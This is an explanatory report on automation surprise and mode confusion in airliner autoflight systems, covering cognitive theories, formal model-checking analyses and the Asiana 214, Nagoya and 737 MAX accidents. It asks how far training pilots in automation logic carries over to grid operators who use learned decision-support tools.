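# Automation surprise and training operators to understand automation, from cockpits to learned grid tools

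## Autopilot modes, mental models and learned grid tools

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected, and the operator notices only from the system's behaviour. Aviation researchers have studied these events since the 1980s. They found that surprises can occur even when the automation works as designed, because the pilots have a wrong or incomplete understanding of that design. Airlines and manufacturers have responded partly by training pilots in how the automation selects its actions.

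Electric grid operators may soon need similar training. Some of the software engineers are building for grid control rooms learns from data or simulated practice, and nobody, including the vendor, can fully explain why it gives a particular answer, so it is unclear how much of aviation's approach would carry over.

### What an autoflight system does

For most of a flight, airline pilots steer through computers. They set targets, choose how the aircraft should reach them, and watch the result. The equipment differs between manufacturers, but the main parts are similar.

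| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Autopilot | Moves the control surfaces to hold or reach a heading, altitude, vertical speed or path |
| Flight director | Shows guidance bars that a pilot can follow when flying by hand |
| Autothrottle (Airbus: autothrust) | Adjusts the engines to hold either a set thrust or a set speed |
| Flight management computer | Stores the route and calculates the path and speeds for the whole flight |
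| Control display unit | Keyboard and screen for entering the route and its altitude and speed limits |
| Mode control panel (Airbus: flight control unit) | Knobs and buttons for immediate targets and for choosing modes |
| Flight mode annunciator | Short text on the main flight display that names the active modes |

A mode is a setting that determines what the automation controls, its target and how it responds to inputs. A typical airliner has about 25 modes, covering thrust and lateral and vertical guidance, according to Boeing researchers quoted in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008).

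The modes also work in pairs, which is one reason they take some learning. Airbus' *Optimum Use of Automation* (2022), a briefing note for flight crews, explains the pairs by which system controls the speed. In a climb, the autothrust holds a fixed thrust and the autopilot controls the speed by raising or lowering the nose. In cruise or on approach, the autopilot holds the altitude or the descent path and the autothrust controls the speed by changing the thrust. The pilot may see the same speed target in both cases, even though a different system is maintaining it.

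Pilots can set targets in two places. For an immediate change, such as a new heading from air traffic control, they dial the target into the mode control panel. For the longer term, they enter a sequence of targets into the flight management computer and engage lateral navigation (LNAV) and vertical navigation (VNAV), the modes that follow the stored route and its vertical profile. They can also combine the two, so that the computer steers along the route while they set the altitude by hand. Pilots can also arm a mode so that it engages later, when a condition is met.

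Modes can also change without a new command from the pilot. These indirect mode changes are triggered by the system's own logic or by a condition in the environment. Sarter and Woods (1993) write in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* that they commonly occur when the aircraft reaches a target, such as an assigned altitude, or when a protection limit takes effect. On the Boeing 737-300, for example, a pilot can select a rate of climb in vertical speed mode. If that rate pushes the airspeed out of its permitted range, the automation reverts to level change mode, and the rate of climb may shift sharply.

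### Surprise, mode confusion and equipment failure

One 737-300 crew described a typical case to Sarter and Woods. Air traffic control had told them to level off at about 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. They did so, but left the old cruise altitude in the flight management computer. When the aircraft reached the point where the display showed the descent beginning, it stayed level, even though the autopilot, autothrottle and VNAV were all engaged. Its speed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots by the time the pilots worked out why. When they started down, the computer used a descent rate of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path, which set off an air traffic control alert.

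Nothing in that aircraft had broken, and the crew's first clue was the behaviour of the aircraft itself. This is the usual pattern, according to Woods and Sarter (1998) in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. Pilots generally miss the misunderstanding on the displays that show what the automation is doing, and notice it when the aircraft flies past a point where they expected it to turn, descend or level off. By then there may be little time to recover.

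Mode confusion is a narrower idea that means believing the automation is in a different mode than it is, or misunderstanding what the current mode does. Rosenkrans gives pilot reports that fit each part of this definition. In one, a 737-700 was turning to an assigned heading when it hit another aircraft's wake, and the automation dropped out of heading select mode. Neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft went about 70 degrees off course before a controller intervened. In the other, a Boeing 757 crew selected flight level change for a descent. The mode engaged, but it did not enforce the altitude restrictions further along the approach, and the aircraft descended below one.

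A pilot can be confused about a mode for an hour without consequence if the aircraft happens to do what the pilot wants. Surprise occurs at the moment the aircraft does something the pilot didn't expect.

An automation surprise differs from a plain equipment failure, such as a sensor sending false data or the autopilot disconnecting because of a fault. A workable test is to ask whether an engineer with the full design documents, given the same inputs and settings, would have predicted what happened. If so, the automation was working, and the surprise came from the operator's understanding of it or from displays that gave the operator too little information. Designers often apply a version of this test. Woods and Sarter report that designers, when confronted with such events, replied that the system had "performed as designed", as though that settled the matter. Trainers still have a problem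 to address, because a pilot could in principle have learned the logic of a working system.

FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), the US aviation regulator's guidance for airlines, treats awareness of autoflight modes and the handling of system failures as separate training topics. In practice, the two overlap. Three of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's survey said that after a partial failure they could not tell which subsystems were still active, so when there is a real fault, the parts that still work can surprise the crew.

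### How pilots came to need a mental model

The research developed around the first "glass cockpit" airliners, in which computer screens replaced many of the traditional dials. In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) followed Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines for three years. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected workload and errors. Among those with more than a year on the 757, roughly 55% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20% said there were modes and features they did not understand. Wiener reported that pilots in these cockpits most often asked what the automation was doing, why it had done that, and what it would do next. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, he wrote that the equipment worked "as advertised"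 but created openings for new and more serious kinds of human error.

To find out what lay behind those ratings, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots of the 737-300 at one airline, asking for detailed accounts of surprises. Only 135 (about 15%) replied, and pilots who had a surprise to report may have been more likely to answer, so the replies are better evidence of what kinds of surprise occur than of how often they occur. Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft in a simulator. The crews learned standard procedures fairly quickly, as "recipes", but late in training many still had trouble when a task was new or when several parts of the system interacted.

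The recipes left out a mental model, the operator's internal understanding of how a system works, which the operator uses to explain and predict its behaviour. A mental model lets a pilot reason about situations that the recipe's writer didn't think of and nobody rehearsed. Mumaw (2000), in *What's it doing now?*, a presentation on Boeing's training work, argued that airlines taught pilots how to operate the automation but neglected why a mode exists and when to use it. He called for a "simple but complete" model covering what each mode is for, how it works, where it suits the task and how it can lead a pilot into a trap. Such a model contains far less than an engineer knows, but it depends on someone, such as an engineer, knowing the automation logic, the rules by which the system turns inputs and settings into actions.

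### What a grid operator does

A grid control room operator also supervises a large technical system through screens, watching how heavily each power line is loaded and whether voltages stay within limits. Too much current overheats a line, excessive voltage damages equipment, and voltage that falls too low can lead to a blackout over a wide area. The operator fits planned maintenance around these limits and steers the system by ordering switching, which means connecting or disconnecting lines and other equipment.

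Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, describe grid operators' work from inside RTE, the French transmission company. Besides rerouting power by switching, operators can change the output of some power stations, use batteries, or limit consumption by a few percent. Some of these steps take effect quickly, but starting a generator can take hours, so operators often have to act before a problem arises. Forecasts covering the next few hours in five-minute steps help, but operators still mostly search for a remedy by hand, drawing on experience, and then check it in a simulation tool. Marot and colleagues add that learning a different part of the grid can take an operator months.

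At the centre of that checking is the power-flow calculation, a physics calculation of how electricity would flow through the grid, and how heavily each line would be loaded, in a given configuration. Its inputs are the connections between lines and substations, the output of each generator and the demand at each point. The program solves for the voltages at which the power entering every point equals the power leaving it, and the flow on each line follows from those voltages. A common shortcut leaves out voltage levels and treats the flow on a line as

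flow = (θ₁ − θ₂) / x

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the voltage angles at the two ends (roughly, how far one end's alternating wave runs ahead of the other's) and x is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current.

Suppose two parallel lines carry 300 megawatts from a power station to a city, and the second has twice the reactance of the first. Both have the same voltage angle difference between their ends, so the first carries 200 megawatts and the second 100. If each line can safely carry 250, the grid looks healthy. But if a storm knocks out the first line, all 300 megawatts move to the second almost at once, 50 more than it can safely carry.

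Operators therefore prepare for the loss of any one element, which engineers call the N-1 criterion. They repeat the calculation with each line, transformer or generator removed in turn, and fix the problems they find before anything fails. In the example, that could mean cutting the transfer to 250 megawatts while both lines are still in service.

### Three kinds of grid tool

Rule-based automation follows logic that engineers wrote and can in principle list in full. Autoflight systems are rule-based, and so is the grid's remedial action scheme, which detects preset conditions and acts automatically. For the two lines above, engineers might install a scheme that immediately cuts the power station's output if the first line trips while the transfer is above 250 megawatts. An operator can read that rule and know what will happen. The effects of larger sets of rules are harder to foresee, even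 for the engineers who wrote them. Rosenkrans reports that researchers found hidden modes and unintended side effects when they mathematically analysed a simplified autoflight design.

An optimiser searches possible plans for good ones. Engineers write down what counts as good, such as low cost, and what limits any plan must respect, such as no overload after the loss of one element. The program may examine more combinations than a person could follow, but it chooses by these written criteria. An operator who doubts a plan can compare its score with an alternative's, or change a limit and run the search again. One example is GridOptions, which searches for a range of different good options and shows the operator evidence for and against them. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call it the first AI-based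 decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room, so a tool described as AI may be an optimiser.

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data or to simulated practice. Three forms matter for the grid:

- A neural-network forecast predicts demand, or wind and solar output, from patterns in past records.
- A reinforcement-learning agent practises on a simulated grid, where a numerical reward marks good results, and then proposes actions such as switching.
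- A language-model assistant, fitted to very large amounts of text, answers questions, summarises procedures or drafts a plan in words.

Products often combine these kinds. An optimiser may plan for tomorrow using a learned forecast of demand, and its plan can then be odd for reasons that its written objective does not reveal. Many products are decision-support tools, which forecast, warn or recommend while a human operator decides and acts. Such a tool can surprise the operator by giving unexpected advice or by not giving a warning the operator expected, but this affects the grid only if the operator follows the advice or accepts the lack of a warning.

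### What "cannot be fully explained" means

The vendor of a learned grid tool knows a good deal about its model, although people sometimes call such models black boxes. The vendor knows what inputs the model takes, what data or simulator was used to train it, what objective it was trained on and how it scored in tests. (A vendor that builds on another company's language model may know less about its training data.) The vendor can also inspect every parameter, but it cannot give a complete and reliable reason for a particular output.

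When an agent recommends opening a switch at a substation, a complete explanation would cover everything that affected the recommendation. A reliable explanation would hold up when conditions change, so an operator could use it to predict what the agent would recommend with less wind or with another line out of service. The vendor may offer a partial explanation, for example that the loading on one line weighed most heavily, or it may build a surrogate model, which is a simple, readable model that imitates the outputs of the complex one. Both can help, but they can be wrong in the unusual cases where the operator needs them most. A language model can write out a reason for its answer, but that text is also an output and may not match the process that produced the answer.

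Even if the operator cannot explain why the agent proposed opening the switch, a power-flow calculation can show whether doing so would relieve the overload, as long as the inputs are right. The operator cannot use the calculation to predict what the agent will propose next time.

Pilots have complained of opaque automation too. In Sarter and Woods's survey, 25 reports concerned a vertical path that pilots could not visualise, so they sometimes failed to anticipate or understand what VNAV did. But engineers had written VNAV's logic, so an instructor with access to their documents could have taught it to pilots. The test for telling a surprise from a failure also depends on those documents, so it is harder to apply to a learned model. When such a model gives bad advice, its code may have run exactly as shipped, yet no specification lists the right answer for every input.

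The first question is whether teaching pilots the automation's logic makes them better at predicting it and less prone to surprise. If it does, the second is how much of that benefit remains for grid operators. Their trainers can teach what a learned model is for, how it has performed and where it tends to fail, but cannot teach the full logic behind its answers.

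## Theory and formal analysis of how automation surprises arise

Teaching pilots the automation's logic can prevent surprises only if the surprises come partly from gaps in that knowledge. Psychologists have investigated whether they do by studying what pilots attend to, trust and remember. Computer scientists have written down the automation's rules and a pilot's likely beliefs about them, then searched for the points where the two differ.

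### Three conditions for a surprise

Woods and Sarter, building on work they published with Billings in 1997, concluded that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide:

- The automation acts without an immediately preceding command from the operator.
- The operator's mental model has a gap about how the automation works in that situation.
- The automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

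The 737-300's automatic reversion from vertical speed to level change mode can meet all three. A pilot who doesn't know the rule behind it has no reason to expect the change. The feedback is also poor, because the 737's flight mode annunciator never displays the name of level change mode, as Javaux (1998) points out in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*. In a climb it shows "N1" and "MCP SPD", and the pilot has to infer the mode from these labels. Pilots can easily miss even clear labels. Boeing's displays briefly put a green box around a new mode, yet Boeing researchers quoted by Rosenkrans reported that 30% to 40% of mode changes go undetected.

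Each condition suggests a different remedy. Designers can reduce uncommanded changes or improve the displays, while training mainly closes gaps in the pilot's mental model. Woods and Sarter drew the list from simulator studies, surveys and incident reports. They saw many coordination problems in full simulated flights, occasional and mostly harmless ones in airline service, and a few that contributed to accidents. This is good evidence that the three conditions tend to occur together, but it is a synthesis of different studies and does not show how much each condition contributes or how many surprises would remain if every pilot knew the rules.

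### Too much trust, or the wrong expectation

Psychologists also disagree about why operators don't see a surprise coming. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) sets out two rival accounts.

In Parasuraman and Manzey's account, the operator begins by trusting the automation to be reliable, and nothing contradicts that belief while it works well. The operator becomes complacent, pays less attention to information that might reveal a problem, and loses track of the situation. A related tendency, automation bias, is to accept a decision aid's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it. The account is normative because it assumes there is a best way to divide one's attention and treats the operator's departure from it as the problem.

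Rankin, Woltjer and Field describe sensemaking, the continuous process of fitting what one observes to what one expects. A crew interprets the displays through a frame, which is its current understanding of the situation, and may overlook cues that don't fit. Surprise comes when the mismatch becomes too large to overlook and the crew has to find another frame. This can happen even to an attentive pilot, who may look straight at a mode label and miss its significance.

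De Boer and Dekker drew different predictions from the two accounts, which they went on to test in a survey of airline pilots.

| | Complacency and automation bias | Sensemaking |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after a surprise | Even one event may reduce it considerably | It need not fall, because the operator can revise the frame instead |
| Discovery | An alert or a colleague plays an important part | The operator can notice alone, once the mismatch is large enough |
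| Main cause | Too much trust and poor awareness of the situation | Too little knowledge of the automation in the current context |

The prediction about discovery seems the weakest way to tell the two accounts apart. A pilot who trusted the autopilot too much could still notice, without help, that the aircraft had flown through its target altitude. The accounts may also cover partly different events. Parasuraman and Manzey were concerned with people who rely on automation when it fails, but many cockpit surprises involve automation that is working. De Boer and Dekker accept that looking at a display without taking it in could fit either account.

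The difference matters for training, though. Lessons on mode logic address the cause when pilots check the annunciator and draw the wrong conclusion, but they may do little for pilots who trust the automation too much to check it. Those pilots need practice in monitoring. Rankin and colleagues would add practice with ambiguous and conflicting information, because a pilot who knows the rules still has to recognise which one applies.

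### How experience simplifies a mental model

Javaux argued that pilots can develop gaps in their mental models through ordinary experience, even if their instructors left nothing out, because they lose parts of a rule and remember a simplified version that works nearly all the time.

With the help of the training department at Sabena, then Belgium's national airline, Javaux wrote out the rules by which four of the 737's vertical modes arm, engage and disengage. There were 44 of them, and he estimated that the full set of modes would have well over a hundred. One rule concerns altitude hold, the mode that keeps the aircraft level. It engages if

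(pilot presses the altitude hold switch) AND NOT (glide slope mode engaged)

In glide slope mode, the aircraft follows a radio beam down to the runway, and the altitude hold switch has no effect. Pilots use the switch several times in a normal flight, almost always with glide slope mode off, so they rarely see this exception. According to Javaux, they forget it and remember only that pressing the switch levels off the aircraft. If a controller asks the crew to stop descending late in an approach, when glide slope mode is on, the pilot presses the switch and then presses it again when nothing happens.

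Javaux called this process frequential simplification and distinguished two frequencies that affect it. One is how often the whole rule comes into play. Pilots seldom meet the reversion out of vertical speed mode, so they remember it poorly, and some don't know it exists. The other is how often a particular condition is true when the rule comes into play. If it is true nearly every time, pilots tend to forget that it is a condition.

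In a go-around, the crew abandons a landing and climbs away. Near the target altitude, the autopilot normally switches to altitude capture, which levels the aircraft off. In its dual-channel configuration, it does this only if the target was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the go-around began and the stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, is in a suitable position. Pilots can forget these conditions because go-arounds are rare and both conditions usually hold when one happens. A pilot who has forgotten them will expect the aircraft to level off, but it may keep climbing at an airport with an unusually low go-around altitude.

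Javaux's other mechanism, inferential simplification, comes from people's habit of looking for patterns. Faced with so many rules, pilots find what several have in common, for example that enough force on the control column disengages a vertical mode. Rules that fit the pattern are easier to learn, but exceptions are harder, and pilots may remember them as though they fit too.

Javaux had first tried a simpler explanation, that pilots forget whichever rules take the most work to apply. He measured the work as the average number of conditions a pilot must check before knowing whether a rule applies. For three conditions joined by AND, each as likely to be true as false, the average is

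1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75

because the pilot can stop at the first false one. He concluded that this measure could not account for the gaps in pilots' knowledge. A rule can be short and still lose a condition, as the altitude hold rule does.

Complicated logic does seem to make a rule hard in other ways. Vakil and Hansman (2000), in *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues in Commercial Aircraft*, asked pilots which mode transitions they found difficult, then counted the independent paths through the logic of each. The transitions that pilots called complex had high counts. Many pilots, across several aircraft types, named transitions for changing to a new altitude and levelling off.

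Javaux's explanation fits the examples well, but the test was not strict. He had to rely on instructors' estimates of how often each condition occurs, which he acknowledged were inaccurate, and researchers already knew about many of the gaps he was explaining. If he is right, flying experience will not correct a simplified rule, since nearly every flight appears to confirm it. A pilot might learn the full rule in training and forget part of it over the next few years, so airlines would have to recreate the rare conditions in recurrent training.

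### Comparing the automation with the pilot's model

An analyst can turn rules like Javaux's into a state machine, which lists a system's possible states and events, and the state that follows each event. Degani and Heymann note in *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction* (2000) that logical statements make up more than 80% of the code in modern autoflight systems, so a large part of these systems' behaviour fits this form. The analyst can write a pilot's mental model in the same way, usually with fewer states and conditions.

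A pilot's model of the automation can be simplified and still be adequate. Degani and Heymann judge it against the pilot's task and the information on the displays. The pilot can safely ignore conditions that make no difference to the task, but must know about those that do and be able to see whether they are true. The pilot can fail if either the knowledge or the displayed information is missing.

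Rushby (2001), in *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods*, used a computer to search for the failures. Let *s* be the state of the automation and *m* the state of the pilot's model. An event *e*, such as a button press or the aircraft nearing an altitude, updates both:

(*s*, *m*) → (δ(*s*, *e*), μ(*m*, *e*))

Here δ stands for the automation's real rules and μ for the rules the pilot believes. The program tries every possible event from an initial pair of states, then from each new pair it reaches. If it finds a pair in which, say, the pilot expects the aircraft to level off but the automation will not do this, it stops and prints the sequence of events that led there. If the number of states is finite, the search can cover every combination. Computer scientists call this technique model checking, and they had mostly used it on computer hardware and communication protocols.

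Leveson, a specialist in software safety, and her colleagues listed about 15 design features, including indirect mode changes, that tend to make operators lose track of modes. Leveson and Palmer then wrote a formal description of part of the MD-88 airliner's autopilot and searched it by hand for those features. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) compares this approach with model checking. Leveson's checklist doesn't require guessing what the pilot believes, but it identifies suspect features of a design, whereas model checking gives a specific sequence of events that would surprise a pilot with a specific belief.

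### An altitude capture that fails

Degani and Heymann's main example is an autopilot that can respond in opposite ways to what looks like the same instruction. A pilot selects an altitude and starts a climb in vertical speed mode. Before the aircraft reaches that altitude, the autopilot automatically switches to altitude capture mode and gradually reduces the rate of climb so that the aircraft levels off smoothly. The height at which capture begins varies from flight to flight, and the pilot doesn't know it in advance.

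In the table below, *a* is the aircraft's current altitude, *c* is the altitude at which capture began, and *d* is a new altitude the pilot selects. The table combines Degani and Heymann's description with Rushby's rules for a climb, and leaves out the other buttons.

| Current state | Event | Condition | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed, with a limit | Aircraft nears the selected altitude | None | Capture; the computer stores *c* |
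| Vertical speed, with a limit | Pilot selects *d* | *d* ≥ *a* | Vertical speed, with a limit |
| Vertical speed, with a limit | Pilot selects *d* | *d* < *a* | Vertical speed, no limit |
| Capture | Pilot selects *d* | *d* ≥ *c* | Capture, now aiming for *d* |
| Capture | Pilot selects *d* | *d* < *c* | Vertical speed, no limit |
| Capture | Aircraft reaches the selected altitude | None | Altitude hold |
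| Vertical speed, no limit | Pilot selects *d* | *d* ≥ *a* | Vertical speed, with a limit |

"With a limit" means that the aircraft will level off at the selected altitude. With no limit, it climbs until somebody intervenes.

The pilot's simpler model differs only in capture mode, where it replaces two rules with one: the aircraft will go to whatever altitude the pilot selects and level off. This model omits the stored altitude *c*. Rushby considers this belief plausible because the aircraft does capture the new altitude in most common circumstances, and Javaux's theory would predict that pilots forget the exception.

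Here are both machines on the same flight, with Degani and Heymann's illustrative altitudes in feet.

| Step | Event | Altitude | Automation | Pilot's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pilot selects 9,000 and starts the climb | 5,000 | Vertical speed, with a limit | Vertical speed, with a limit |
| 2 | Aircraft nears 9,000 | 7,000 | Capture; *c* = 7,000 | Capture |
| 3 | Climb continues | 8,500 | Capture | Capture |
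| 4 | Pilot selects 6,000 | 8,500 | Vertical speed, no limit: keeps climbing | Capture: descends to 6,000 |

They diverge at step 4. Because 6,000 is below 7,000, the autopilot cancels the capture and the aircraft keeps climbing. If the controller had asked for 8,000, the aircraft would have descended and levelled off as the pilot expected. Both altitudes are below the aircraft, and the pilot selects both by turning the same knob in the same direction.

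A crew reported this surprise to NASA's confidential incident system in 1989. They were climbing to 27,000 feet and had reached 26,500 when a controller told them to descend to 24,000. The autopilot was already in capture mode. When the first officer selected the new altitude, the aircraft kept climbing, at only about 300 feet per minute, with no altitude warning. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, when they were at 28,500. One report can't show how often this happens, but it confirms that the sequence occurs outside a computer model.

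Reading the training manual would not have solved the problem. According to the manual, selecting a new altitude during capture returns the autopilot to vertical speed mode. A pilot who applied the usual rules for that mode would expect a limit only if the new altitude was still ahead of the aircraft. When Rushby ran this version of the pilot's model, it also failed, but in the opposite direction.

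| Altitude selected while climbing through 8,500 | What the aircraft does | Model from common experience | Model from the manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,800 (illustrative) | Climbs and levels off | Correct | Correct |
| 8,000 | Descends and levels off | Correct | Wrong: expects an endless climb |
| 6,000 | Climbs without limit | Wrong: expects a descent | Correct |

Degani and Heymann argue that teaching pilots the full rule, including *c*, still wouldn't be enough, because the displays never show *c*. Suppose two aircraft have climbed at different rates and are both now passing 8,500 feet in capture mode, aiming for 9,000. One began its capture at 7,000 and the other at 7,800 (again, illustrative numbers). Both pilots select 7,500. The first aircraft descends and levels off, since 7,500 is above 7,000, and the second climbs without limit, since 7,500 is below 7,800. The displays and the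 pilots' actions can be the same in both cockpits, so no rule based on what the displays show at that moment can correctly predict what both aircraft will do. A pilot could memorise the altitude at which capture begins, but Rushby regards this as feasible only in theory.

Rushby proposed either a light beside the altitude window that comes on when the aircraft is going to level off, or new logic that makes the autopilot fly to whatever altitude the pilot selects during capture. Without such a change, an instructor can't teach pilots to predict the outcome reliably, but can teach them that it is unpredictable and that they should check that the aircraft has started to descend. Woods and Sarter heard of airline staff giving similar warnings about other automation, such as "be careful, it can burn you".

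### What the comparison can prove

Model checking is most convincing when it finds a disagreement, because a single sequence of events is enough to prove that a given belief about the automation is wrong, and engineers can then try that sequence in a simulator. It can also find faults in a proposed repair. In his 2002 paper, Rushby analysed another cancelled capture, from a NASA simulator study in which an MD-88 captain adjusted the climb rate a tenth of a second after capture had begun. The aircraft climbed through its assigned altitude of 5,000 feet and levelled off at about 5,500. The model checker found the sequence in about a quarter of a second.

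Leveson and Palmer had suggested a repair for that case. When Rushby added it to his description, the program found a new surprise. Selecting altitude hold now disarmed the capture, though it was still armed in the pilot's model. He made another change, found another disagreement, and changed the design again before the search found no more. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might upset other parts of the system, but they had not reported this effect when they examined it by hand.

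Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about whether capture was armed could become wrong at any time. The program found numerous errors. He then added a light showing whether capture was armed and had the simulated pilot check it before every action, which eliminated the errors that affected the pilot's actions. Designers could use the same approach to test a display before building it.

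A search that finds no mismatch shows only that the two written descriptions agree on the property the analyst chose to compare, for every sequence of events the analyst allowed. Rushby did not claim that his description matched the real MD-88 autopilot. Analysts also can't observe a pilot's mental model directly, so they base their description of it on training material, experts' suggestions or common expectations, and a real pilot may believe something else. The method does not estimate how often a surprise will occur, and Rushby's version does not account for a pilot who is too busy to look at the display or can't recall the right rule in time.

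Researchers have since extended the technique. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines model checking with simulations of pilots and automation interacting over time. *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* (Byrnes and Sturton, 2019) applies it to driving. The paper reports 23 transitions for which the specification did not define a single behaviour, and 52 that failed at least one check on whether the system made its state clear to the driver.

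All this work depends on someone being able to write down the automation's rules. A learned model has no such rules to find, and even an autopilot's can be difficult to write down. Javaux began with the 737's operations manual and found it incomplete in some places and wrong in others. To finish his 44 rules, he needed the maintenance training manual, interviews with instructors and a maintenance engineer, and several simulator sessions.

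## Accident and incident reports from aviation and the grid

Model checking can prove that a surprise is possible. Accident investigators start from an actual crash or blackout and use recordings and interviews to work out what the automation did and what its operators expected. In three well-known airline accidents, the crews had to contend with automation rules that engineers had written deliberately.

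### Asiana 214

On July 6, 2013, in good visibility, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall short of the runway in San Francisco, and three passengers died. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the crew had mismanaged the descent and were well above the normal path five nautical miles from the runway. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected flight level change, a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the mode control panel. That altitude was 3,000 feet, according to AIN's *Asiana 214*, and the aircraft was already below it, so the automation began a climb.

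The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Moving the levers switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. The speed fell to the intended 137 knots and kept falling. At about 200 feet the crew realised they were low and slow, but they did not begin a go-around until below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away.

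The NTSB concluded that the pilot had a "faulty mental model" of the automation's logic. He misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle share control of speed in flight level change, what happens when a pilot overrides the levers in that mode, and when the autothrottle engages by itself. The 777's autothrottle can respond automatically to a sharp drop in speed, but not in HOLD. Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB member and former airline pilot, said at the board's hearing that the pilot had expected the aircraft to do something "it wasn't designed to do", according to AOPA, a US pilots' association.

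If both flight directors had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have gone into speed mode and held 137 knots, which could have saved the flight. Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of turning both off for a visual approach and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. This crew followed it loosely and never had both off at the same time. Few pilots would guess that turning off the flight directors, which display guidance bars, could restore automatic speed control.

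The NTSB listed the complexity of these systems as a contributing factor, and said that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described them inadequately. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the board asked the FAA to require better 777 training on autothrottle modes. It also wanted Boeing's demonstration of stall protection to show when the autothrottle does not protect against low speed. Finally, it recommended that an expert panel identify the most effective ways to teach pilots how automation works, so it evidently considered that question unsettled.

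According to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, Asiana argued instead for changing the aircraft so that the autothrottle would keep controlling speed in this situation and an audible warning would sound when it stopped. KQED also reported that US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem before the crash.

Besides the pilot's misunderstanding, the NTSB's statement of probable cause includes the mismanaged descent, poor monitoring of airspeed and the late go-around, and it lists fatigue and weak supervision as contributing factors. Asiana's procedures required a stable approach by 500 feet. At that height the engines were at idle and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the path. A crew with the same wrong idea of HOLD would probably have avoided the crash by following the procedure and going around.

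The accident also doesn't show how often pilots make this mistake, because an investigation of one crash does not count the flights on which a crew entered HOLD in the same way and then noticed the falling speed. Airlines had flown the 777 with an autothrottle for 18 years, and some other pilots had found it confusing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014).

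### Nagoya

In April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) that the first officer had accidentally activated the go-around lever while flying by hand. Thrust increased, and when the crew later engaged the autopilot, it raised the nose to climb. The pilots still wanted to land, so they pushed the control column forward.

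Learmount explained in *Flight International* why this failed. In every other autopilot mode, enough force on the column would have disconnected the autopilot. European certification authorities had required an exception for go-around mode, because a crew might need it at the last moment of an automatic landing in near-zero visibility. The authorities wanted pilots to be able to cancel it only by a deliberate action.

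The autopilot therefore stayed on and gradually moved the stabiliser to raise the nose, while the pilots used the elevator, which the control column moves, to lower it. By the time they disconnected the autopilot, the elevator could no longer overcome the stabiliser. The anti-stall system then added thrust, which pushed the nose up further, to 52 degrees, and the aircraft stalled and fell.

Javaux's theory predicts that pilots will forget this kind of exception. But the investigators could not ask the pilots what they believed, and accounts differ even on whether they knew which mode they were in. Learmount inferred from their actions that they did not. According to the synopsis in the University of Bielefeld's *The A300 Crash in Nagoya*, the captain noticed go-around mode and repeatedly told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot, but it stayed on for about another 40 seconds. By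 that account, the crew could read the display but did not act on it correctly, even though disconnecting the autopilot was the procedure in the operations manual for this situation.

Hindsight makes such cases look simpler than they were. Anyone who knows how the flight ended can see that the mode label was the most important clue, but the pilots had to notice it among everything else they were seeing and hearing while the aircraft pitched up near the ground.

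The Japanese commission blamed the design of the flight-control computer as well as the pilots and the airline's training, according to FlightGlobal. Airbus had recommended a modification in 1993 that would let force on the column disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode, but China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft. In March 1996 the European authorities dropped their requirement for the exception. Pilots of aircraft without the exception don't need to learn it.

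### The 737 MAX

An instructor at Asiana or China Airlines could have looked up the relevant rule, but Boeing left the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) out of the 737 MAX's pilot manuals. The crew of Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, did not know MCAS existed.

Boeing added MCAS, which could lower the nose by moving the stabiliser, so that the MAX would handle like the previous 737. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues applied the kind of formal comparison that Degani had used on altitude capture. The 737 has a safeguard against a stabiliser that moves when it shouldn't. If the pilot pulls the column the opposite way, a switch under the cockpit floor stops the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. MCAS has to work while the pilot is pulling back, so the designers made it disable that switch.

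| What is moving the stabiliser nose-down | What happens when the pilot pulls back |
|---|---|
| Autopilot | The motor stops |
| MCAS | The motor keeps running |

A pilot who can't tell which system is moving the stabiliser can't predict what pulling back will do, even though the designers could predict it exactly. The altitude-capture autopilot posed the same problem.

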